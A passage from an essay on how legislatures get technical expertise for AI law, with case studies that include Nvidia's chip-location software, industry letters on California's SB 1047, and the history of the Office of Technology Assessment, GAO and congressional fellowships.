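In early May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said he would propose a law to track the location of AI chips after they are sold. Nvidia had publicly claimed that it couldn't track its products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster replied that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Two people with direct knowledge also told Reuters that Google tracked the AI chips in its own data centers, though that is easier than tracking chips a customer has bought.

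Nvidia's claim that it couldn't track chips could have meant that it had no tracking product, which was probably true, or that nobody could build one, which the independent experts denied. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also told reporters there was "no evidence" that smugglers were taking its chips to China, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports.

Nvidia also had to consider a Chinese audience. China accounted for $17 billion of its revenue in the financial year ending in January 2025. When the country's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July over its H20 chip, Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors" (Fortune, 2025). In August its security chief went further in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calling hard-wired controls "an open invitation for disaster". He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote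 control for the customer's parking brake.

These are reasonable arguments against a kill switch, but they don't apply to software that only estimates a chip's location. The post accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", which seems to allow the product Nvidia confirmed four months later.

That product was software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia had already demonstrated it privately. Customers would choose whether to install it, and Nvidia's servers could read data from the chips but not send commands to them. This was the most informative statement Nvidia had made, because it risked leading Congress to require the software and Chinese buyers to distrust the chips.

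Nvidia's announcement for customers described the same software as a way to save power, find hot spots and replace failing parts. In it, the company said its chips have no "hardware tracking technology". That is consistent with the Reuters story, since the tracking is in software, but a legislator who had read only the announcement could easily have missed that Nvidia now had a way to locate chips.

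The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, came out against the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". "New" was fair, and so was "untested" if it meant that nobody had publicly tried the mechanisms against smugglers. "Potentially infeasible" is almost impossible to prove wrong because it makes no definite claim. Three months earlier, one of the association's largest members had confirmed that it had a working version of the simplest mechanism.

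Neuffer might answer that he meant mechanisms built into the chip, not software like Nvidia's, which runs on the customer's computer. But a draft of the bill had offered inspections and attestations as alternatives since July 2025. He also named no specific mechanism and gave no test result, so his statement is close to the predictable objection in the Bayes example and deserves about as much weight.

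In October 2026 MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether its software, by then called Fleet Intelligence, could be used to prevent smuggling. Nvidia didn't answer directly, but sent a statement calling the diversion of controlled products "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. Whether smuggling matters is a fair question, but it is separate from whether the software could prevent it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the exchange.

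In an interview the magazine published on 12 November, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the bill's requirements. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said that they never put anything in writing and that he hadn't asked why Nvidia wasn't already adopting the tools voluntarily. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

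If the representatives said this, it was an admission against interest. But the only public source is Foster, who co-sponsors the bill and so has an interest of his own. To allow for that in the Bayes example, suppose he would always report a real concession and has a 5% chance of reporting one after a conversation that contained none, through a misunderstanding or wishful memory. His report would then lower the 30% to about 15%, whereas a concession from the company itself would lower it to 10%. His account is still useful evidence, and it fits what Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025.

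Nvidia's conduct changed on 30 November, when it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The announcement gave no starting date.

In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", the use that Nvidia had declined to discuss in October. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. At the hearing, he told senators that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

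Huang's admission about smuggling would have meant much more in May 2025, when he told reporters there was no evidence of it. By the end of that year, American prosecutors had brought cases over attempts to send China more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. By December 2026, a denial would have been hard to sustain in front of senators considering three chip bills, so he had little to lose by admitting it. The new requirement is better evidence than the testimony because Nvidia could lose some customers over it.

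### What the chip-tracking case settles

Nvidia can supply software that estimates the location of at least its recent chips when the owner cooperates, and it is requiring its customers to use that software. Anyone who still says that this is infeasible needs to explain why the software doesn't show otherwise.

A mandate covering every exported chip is a larger undertaking than a tool that customers install. Nvidia tells developers that Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that runs on the customer's machines and sends data to a cloud service. A customer who wants to buy Nvidia's next chips has a good reason to keep that program running, but a smuggler has just as good a reason to remove it. The tool covers somewhat more than 100,000 chips, while Nvidia sells millions of data center chips a year, so its record so far comes from a small group of mostly willing customers.

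Even voluntary location checks could help investigators. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would let it set aside chips that were very likely still in the right place and concentrate on the rest. This works best if most honest owners take part, which supports a mandate, though a mandate might still be hard to run.

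Foster has also said that he will propose a stricter law next year, under which a chip could not connect without a valid licence. We can infer very little about that proposal from Nvidia's concessions, because stopping unlicensed chips from starting up would be technically harder than locating them, as Reuters noted in 2025, and is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia has consistently opposed.

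Supporters of the bill have stretched Nvidia's words too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional", which comes directly before "software features" in Nvidia's post. That word counts against the Action Fund's argument, because software that the law requires is not optional. The Action Fund also says Nvidia considers software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and concludes that a feasibility study would be an unnecessary delay. But software that is feasible to develop may still need testing against people who are trying to defeat it.

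### The developers' letters on SB 1047

Several frontier developers wrote to California's politicians in 2024 about SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models instead. Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from publishing open models.

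Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that OpenAI's letter didn't criticise a single provision. He added that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. This was a good answer to the prediction that companies would leave, and it required no knowledge of machine learning.

Anthropic's letters were more useful. In July 2024 it listed the clauses it objected to and proposed replacements, including removing penalties that applied before any harm had occurred. The legislature adopted several of its changes. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. He was conceding that his company could accept a law that would bind it. But Anthropic markets itself on safety and may have expected the law to burden its rivals more,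 so the concession wasn't wholly against its interest.

Others in the industry also disagreed with the opponents. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, said that California should probably pass the bill, but he was also suing OpenAI at the time. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging Newsom to sign the bill. They had less to gain than Musk, and some had a lot to lose. Their support was evidence that people inside the companies thought the bill's duties were reasonable, but it couldn't show how a court would interpret those duties.

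SB 53, the lighter law that replaced the bill, took effect in January 2026. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco and continue to release models. So the broadest prediction, that a state safety law would drive the industry out of California, looks wrong.

The prediction about SB 1047 remains untested because SB 53 left out the parts most likely to deter anyone, such as the responsibility for modified copies. Much of what remained was similar to what the leading developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed to publish safety frameworks. Their calm response to SB 53 shows that they can tolerate having to publish and follow a safety plan, but not that they could have tolerated SB 1047.

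Even these duties may tempt a company to promise less next time, because critics can check its conduct against any safeguards it describes in detail. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

Predictions are also hard to check because the predicted outcome can have other causes, as Meta's forecast about open models shows. In July 2025, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and before SB 53 became law, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish openly. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, many people would have blamed the bill for Meta's caution.

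Companies can easily threaten to leave a market, but leaving is expensive, so these threats deserve particular caution. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with Europe's AI Act but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

### Forecast and actual compliance costs

AI laws are too new for companies to have much of a track record, but older regulations offer a larger sample. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast costs of 28 rules with later studies of their actual costs. Most were American rules on pollution or workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

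The study's forecasts were mainly the regulators' own, so it can't show how far off the companies' public warnings were, although people often cite it as proof that industry exaggerates. Some exaggeration may have reached the forecasts anyway, because agencies get much of their cost data from the companies they regulate.

For the federal environmental and workplace rules, however, regulators often accurately forecast the cost of each unit of compliance, such as fitting one filter or removing one tonne of a pollutant. When these unit forecasts were wrong, they were too low about as often as too high. Total costs came in below forecast largely because companies did less than the regulators had expected. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to fit filters at $1 million each, and only 60 do. The agency had the price of a filter right, but the total is $60 million instead of $100 million and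 the air is dirtier than the agency promised.

New York City's law on hiring software probably had a low total cost because so few employers posted an audit. A low total cost is therefore weak evidence that a company's objection was wrong, unless the rule also achieved its purpose.

Harrington and his colleagues did find that forecasts consistently overestimated unit costs where rules used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. These incentives let companies look for the cheapest way to comply, and companies found methods the forecasters hadn't thought of. This suggests being more sceptical of cost forecasts for AI rules that set a result and leave the method open, as the Chip Security Act partly does. If a rule prescribes one technique, engineers' estimate of its cost is more likely to hold.

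### When the industry was right

In 2007 the US Congress required fuel companies to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from material such as grass and wood waste. The target for 2012 was 500 million gallons. Congress hoped that a guaranteed market would lead companies to build the factories, much as its emissions limits had led carmakers to put catalytic converters in nearly every new car.

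The factories didn't materialize. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could lower the target if it expected a shortfall. It lowered the target, but still predicted several million gallons a year for 2010 and 2011, when refiners could buy essentially none and had to pay for credits instead. For 2012 the agency predicted more than 8 million gallons, and producers delivered about 20,000.

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, sued the EPA. It had a strong financial interest in the case, since its members sold the fuel that the biofuel would replace. In January 2013 a federal appeals court summed up the agency's approach as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The court agreed that the EPA had deliberately leaned towards optimism when the law called for a neutral prediction.

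A legislator could have seen that the refiners' objection deserved more weight than the plastics industry's. It rested on a number anybody could check, the gallons of fuel on sale. The duty also fell on refiners, who couldn't make up for other companies' failure to produce the fuel, while the carmakers of the 1970s could at least redesign their own cars or buy converters from suppliers who already knew the chemistry.

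Software companies have also won an argument of this kind. In 2023 WhatsApp and Signal objected to a clause in Britain's Online Safety Bill that could make them scan encrypted messages for images of child abuse. They said nobody could do this without breaking the privacy that encryption provides, and threatened to leave the country. That September a minister told Parliament that the regulator would use the power only where scanning was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy, which no available method met. The clause stayed in the Act. WhatsApp and Signal had an obvious interest in the outcome, but independent security researchers had made the same argument for years.

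## How legislatures obtain technical expertise

When WhatsApp and Signal objected to scanning encrypted messages, British legislators could compare the companies' claims with research that independent researchers had already published. Often no such research exists, or nobody on a legislator's staff knows where to find it. Few legislators have technical training, so they depend on a handful of sources of expertise, which differ in speed and funding.

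| Channel | What it supplies | Speed | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house assessment office | Long, reviewed studies that set out options | A year or more | The legislature |
| Research service | Answers to questions, short reports | Hours to weeks | The legislature |
| Placed fellow | Daily advice inside one office | Immediate, for a year or two | Foundations, sometimes companies |
| Expert commission | Agreed recommendations | Months | A government or the experts' employers |
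| Hearing | Testimony on the record | Days to weeks | The witnesses' employers |
| Member with technical training | Judgment during negotiations | Immediate | Nobody extra |

The fast channels, such as fellows, mostly pass on knowledge that others have produced. A fellow can tell a senator within hours whether a watermark survives cropping, but only if researchers have already tested it.

Hearings are the most visible channel and the one most exposed to testimony from witnesses with a stake in the outcome. Legislators can question the witnesses, but they need to know enough to ask good questions. Companies also teach legislators' staff in less public settings. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from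 Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Congress was preparing to consider AI legislation at the time, and the companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because members were tired of relying on the executive branch's experts to judge its own projects. The fullest account is the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The research service was a candidate to take over OTA's work, but its account quotes both OTA's critics and its defenders at length.

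A board of six senators and six representatives ran the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Each party held half the seats, regardless of which party controlled Congress, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. OTA's director was a nonvoting member of the board. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start one, and so could the director after consulting the board.

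For a major study, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel of specialists and interested groups, hired contractors to do part of the research, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report described the options and their likely effects without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that this made OTA more useful to Congress than the National Academies, which usually try to get diverse experts to agree on a recommendation. Many members would rather see the pros and cons and decide for themselves.

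From 1985 Congress limited the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to 143 employees, though a 1993 count, which probably included contractors, was 210. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. OTA produced about 750 publications, roughly 33 a year, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

### Why Congress closed it

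Even OTA's supporters complained that it was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said too many arrived well after Congress had decided. An 18-month study of the best AI models would describe ones that developers had already replaced.

Critics also accused OTA of bias. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for it that was highly sceptical of President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of trying to discredit the plan. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they commended it, but a Heritage publication described them as unsympathetic to missile defence too. The same publication praised OTA's quality controls. OTA's evenly split board evidently didn't convince Republicans that the staff were neutral,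 perhaps because Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and promised a smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay in the archive of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes their proposal to abolish OTA and let the Congressional Research Service take over many of its duties. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, conceded that OTA had done a good job but said other agencies did the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the General Accounting Office, as Congress's audit office was then called, employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Congress ended OTA's funding in 1995.

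Later events support Inouye. The audit office published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020, fewer than one a year. Congress turned to the National Academies more often at first, but soon went back to using them about as much as before. Congress should have lost much less when OTA closed if other bodies had been duplicating its work.

### Whether OTA's reports changed laws

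The best-known example is a 1983 review of polygraph research by the Office of Technology Assessment, which found very little evidence that the tests worked for screening employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose. Legislators cited the review, but trade unions had campaigned against the tests for years, so Congress might have passed the ban without it.

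Supporters also credit OTA with saving hundreds of millions of dollars on computers for the Social Security Administration, and with helping to persuade Congress to abandon a costly synthetic fuels programme. Falling oil prices were at least as good a reason to abandon that programme.

OTA's scepticism about missile defence has held up well, since nobody has built the near-perfect shield that Reagan described. But Congress continued to fund the research, and the paper gave OTA's opponents one of their main arguments for closing the office. There is reasonable evidence that members of Congress used OTA's reports and some evidence that the reports affected particular laws, but no one has shown how often a law would have been different without them.

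### The science team at the Government Accountability Office

In 2019 the audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at Congress's direction. The team has grown from 49 staff in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). By February 2025 it had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page briefings, each of which takes about three months. In 2024 it also gave more than 90 consultations, some within 24 hours, in which staff might review a draft bill or help a member prepare for a hearing.

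GAO's total works out to about 14 publications a year, less than half of OTA's rate, although the two totals count different things. GAO has dealt with the complaint about speed better than OTA did, mainly by offering shorter products. It says it has substantially closed the gaps in scientific support that the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments, identified in 2019, but this is its assessment of its own work, written for the committees that fund it.

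*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), by GAO's acting head, lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has finished or started since 2019. Of the eight with artificial intelligence in their titles, five are about its use in particular fields, such as drug development and forecasting natural disasters, and three are about generative AI itself. A legislator drafting a rule for frontier developers would find useful background in those three, but would probably need a consultation to find out whether a particular clause could work.

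Brown also lists laws that drew on GAO's findings, including more than 30 provisions in the 2026 spending bills. Most concern health spending, benefits, defence and improper payments, and Brown doesn't attribute any of them to a technology assessment. The assessments may still have had an effect, since they offer options and it is hard to trace an option to a law. But GAO's record of changing laws comes from its audits, so it shouldn't count as evidence of the science team's influence.

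The team's funding also depends on disputes unrelated to science. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office disputes GAO's authority. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut GAO's funding by 25%, or about $200 million. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would instead give GAO the $860 million it requested. The two chambers have until 11 December to agree on a budget or extend the current one. Even the larger amount would leave GAO with about 10% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024, because its costs have risen faster than its budget. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* reports that GAO officials feared deep cuts could end technology assessments. The center wants Congress to bring back OTA,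 so it has a reason to stress the danger.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 House Democrats proposed $6 million (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). That was less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation, and the final spending law left out the proposed funding. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats requested the same amount (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025).

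The latest attempt began on 29 October 2026, when Democratic Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten and Foster and Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte announced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology (Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the bill as a way to help lawmakers deal with AI.

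Other proposals would build on GAO instead. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published two draft bills in July 2026. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make GAO's science team permanent in law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create an office for a congressional science and technology adviser, which the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended in 2019. The academy wanted the adviser to help committees recruit technical staff, because it thought Congress was losing its ability to absorb advice. The number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015.

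A new office probably would not be enough, because a committee with nobody who can read a technical report gains little from receiving more of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) supports rebuilding OTA but argues that the office would have to make members want to bring it their questions early. Members who use the office would also have a reason to defend its budget. The academy didn't evaluate reopening OTA. One of its panel members, Michael McCord, later said that Congress had consistently chosen not to reopen it for 25 years, and he doubted that support for it would last.

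### Fellows in congressional offices

Fellowship programmes place specialists in legislators' offices, usually for a year or two, and pay their salaries. TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, including 15 in January 2026. The 2026 fellows advise on subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 alumni had become full-time congressional staff by the end of 2025, so about a quarter of the fellows have stayed on.

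Fellowships can bring technical experts into a legislature quickly. In 2023, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) recruited six AI specialists for the Senate within weeks. One of them, a machine learning researcher who joined Senator Mark Kelly's office, had a panel interview on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August (Wagstaff, 2026). The other five went to the offices of four other senators and the Senate Banking Committee (Akin Gump, *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors*, 2023).

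Fellows bring contributory expertise, and the staff around them can pick up some of their fluency. But Congress has 535 voting members, so a group of 15 fellows reaches fewer than 3% of their offices. When a fellow leaves, the office may also lose most of what it has learned.

### The dispute over Horizon's funding

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism and has long worried that future AI could threaten human survival.

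Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, also had one, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

Critics told Politico that this gave a private foundation too much influence over what Congress worried about. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, feared that legislators would neglect existing harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had links to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its officers sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have policy interests.

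Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening or placing fellows. It also said its grant to OpenAI gave it no shares, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. The senators' offices that answered said the senators made their own decisions.

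The reply about screening isn't fully convincing. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates to share a worldview. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) went too far in calling the influence covert, because Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a better criticism by asking for full disclosure of where the fellows' money came from.

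Stretton's rule would also exclude many other fellows. Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for the AAAS fellows working on AI. TechCongress tries to limit the problem by taking no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder, and says that funders play no part in deciding who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. The cap is sensible, but several funders could still share an interest.

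Later evidence of Horizon's influence is suggestive but thin. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points to two fellows whose profiles mention work on export controls, and to Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The bill would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but Congress left it out of that year's final defence act. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Banks was already a prominent critic of China, so he might have introduced it without a fellow, or wanted a fellow because of his interest in the subject.

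The Examiner counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, which makes a simple partisan plan unlikely. The licensing law that critics feared in 2023 hasn't passed, so any agenda the fellows shared has had limited success.

Funders can shape policy by deciding which specialists Congress gets for free, even if they give no one instructions. If a foundation pays for specialists in bioweapons and nobody pays for specialists in hiring software, congressional offices will be better informed about bioweapons. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, roughly 30% of OTA's 1995 budget adjusted for inflation. Zwetsloot himself said that government offices should ideally have permanent technical staff, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them. Congress could reduce its dependence on donors by paying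 for such staff.

### Parliamentary offices in Europe

Several European parliaments set up technology offices in the 1980s and 1990s, partly inspired by OTA, and most have outlived it. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with charitable donations after the government declined to pay for it. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. Its board includes members of both chambers and outside scientists. The office is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review. Doctoral students on three-month fellowships write many of them, often with funding from research councils or learned societies.

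Britain combined an in-house office with fellows placed in it, avoiding some of the weaknesses of each approach. Permanent staff supervise the fellows, who write for the whole of Parliament, and the briefings are short enough for a busy member to read. But the office can't test a new claim about chip security in a four-page briefing, so it relies heavily on existing research.

Germany's parliament has contracted its assessments to a research institute in Karlsruhe since 1990, and these assessments can take as long as those of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did. In France, 18 deputies and 18 senators sit on the parliamentary assessment office and write its reports themselves, with help from staff. This takes members more time but makes it likely that at least a few of them understand the subject. In the European Parliament, a panel of members commissions studies from outside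 researchers.

European offices aren't always safe from cuts. Denmark's Board of Technology, known for asking panels of citizens to question experts and write recommendations, lost its public funding in 2011 and became a private foundation. An assessment office also doesn't guarantee a workable law. The European Parliament had its assessment panel throughout the negotiations on the AI Act, and the Act still set deadlines that relied on technical standards nobody had written. The panel may have prevented other mistakes, but there is no way to count them.

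### California's working group

California got its advice from a temporary group. When Governor Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked several experts to help the state develop an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. They did not all start from the same position. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, while Cuéllar had called for a national registry of large models.

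The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version in June. The work took about nine months, half as long as many OTA studies. The report supported transparency about safety practices, whistleblower protections, reporting of harmful incidents and outside evaluation, but didn't endorse a particular bill.

The report's link to the law, SB 53, is unusually easy to trace. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and said he was drawing on the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September.

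Most of these ideas weren't new, since SB 1047 had also required safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The group's main contribution was probably political. It gave the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, recommendations from experts he had chosen himself, which he could accept in another bill. The legislature didn't follow all of the group's advice. The experts had favoured outside evaluation, and the July version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

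A temporary commission can finish before its evidence goes out of date, and the legislature doesn't have to maintain it afterwards. But whoever appoints the members has a lot of influence over the result, and once the commission dissolves, nobody has the job of telling legislators when its advice no longer applies.

### Bill Foster and other members with technical training

Before he entered Congress in 2008, Representative Bill Foster worked for more than 20 years at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, and designed chips for particle detectors. That experience helped him dispute Nvidia's 2025 claim that it couldn't track its chips after sale. A member without his training might not have known to question the claim, and would have had to find an independent engineer before disputing it.

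A few of his colleagues also have relevant training. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and ran a video game company, and Beyer began studying for a master's in machine learning in his seventies. All three sponsor the new bill for a technology office, although they need its help less than other members do.

Members with technical training can use their knowledge where no witness or adviser is present, such as in a private negotiation over the wording of a clause. Their colleagues may also trust them more than a lobbyist. But they have only one vote each, and their training covers only some of the questions a bill raises. Foster sponsors bills that depend on his technical claims, which his colleagues can't easily check. A legislature can't plan on having such members, because voters choose them mostly for other reasons.

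### What would show that expertise improves AI law

Testing whether more expertise produces better AI laws requires a definition of "better". Possible measures include how often a legislature repeals a duty because nobody can meet it, how often a law misses the systems it was meant to cover, and whether it reduces the harm it was aimed at. The number of reports an office reads, or how often members cite them, measures only whether they use advice.

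In the experiment closest to this question, Max Crowley and colleagues randomly selected some congressional offices for a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy. They reported in 2021 that these offices valued research more than the others did and used it more in the bills they introduced. The experiment didn't test whether those bills were better, or whether they would have worked if Congress had passed them.

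In another experiment, published the same year, Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors in Brazil to a session about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Attending raised the chance that a mayor's town sent such letters by about 10 percentage points. This probably improved policy, because there was already good evidence that the letters worked. Very few AI policy measures have comparable evidence, so legislators who become better informed may mainly learn that nobody knows which measures work.

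In 2020 Jesse Crosson and colleagues found that members of Congress with more experienced legislative staff were more successful at moving their bills forward. This suggests that permanent staff have an advantage over fellows who leave after a year. But able members may also attract experienced staff, and a poor bill can still move forward.

None of these studies is about AI. Comparing laws from before and after OTA closed in 1995 would not isolate the effect of the closure, because Congress changed in too many other ways that year. For example, the new House majority cut committee staff by about a third.

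Fellowships offer a better opportunity for an experiment, because programmes could randomly choose which of the interested offices get a fellow. Reviewers who didn't know which offices had one could then look for technical mistakes in each office's AI bills. Suppose 40% of bills from offices without a fellow contained a serious mistake, and a fellow reduced that to 20%. Researchers would need about 80 offices in each group, with one bill from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. TechCongress places about 15 fellows a year, so it would need more than five years to run the experiment alone, though several programmes together could do it in two or three. They would have to stop letting fellows and offices choose each other, which both sides might dislike. The experiment would also measure only technical mistakes, and even a fellow with expertise in deepfakes might not have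 prevented the legal problems that made California's election laws fail in court.

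## Combining competences, and the questions expertise does not settle

California's election-deepfake laws needed a constitutional lawyer as well as someone who knew how people make deepfakes. Few people have both kinds of expertise. A team can cover the necessary fields between its members, but getting what each member knows into the proposal is difficult.

### What a mixed team needs

Specialists often use the same word for different things. A statistician calls an estimate biased if it tends to be wrong in one direction, while an employment lawyer uses "bias" to mean unfair treatment. They could both approve a duty to "remove bias" without noticing that they disagree about what it requires. A team therefore needs a translator with enough interactional expertise in both fields to spot such disagreements.

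Each specialist also needs the right to block claims in their own field. Suppose five people vote on a rule about models that companies have "released", and only the lawyer sees that the word doesn't cover models a company runs internally. The lawyer would lose four to one, even though the other four have no relevant knowledge.

Vetoes can block sound drafts, because specialists make mistakes too. If each of the five wrongly objected to 10% of sound drafts, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). It helps if they have to give written reasons and suggest wording they would accept. Each veto should also apply only to the specialist's own field, so the lawyer can block a sentence about what a court will do but not an estimate of what retraining costs.

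Finally, the team needs outside reviewers, because people who chose each other and have worked together for months tend to overlook the same things. The reviewers should see the draft before publication, while the authors can still change their minds without embarrassment, and at least one reviewer should expect the proposal to fail.

### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a good test of these conditions. The Code spells out the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way.

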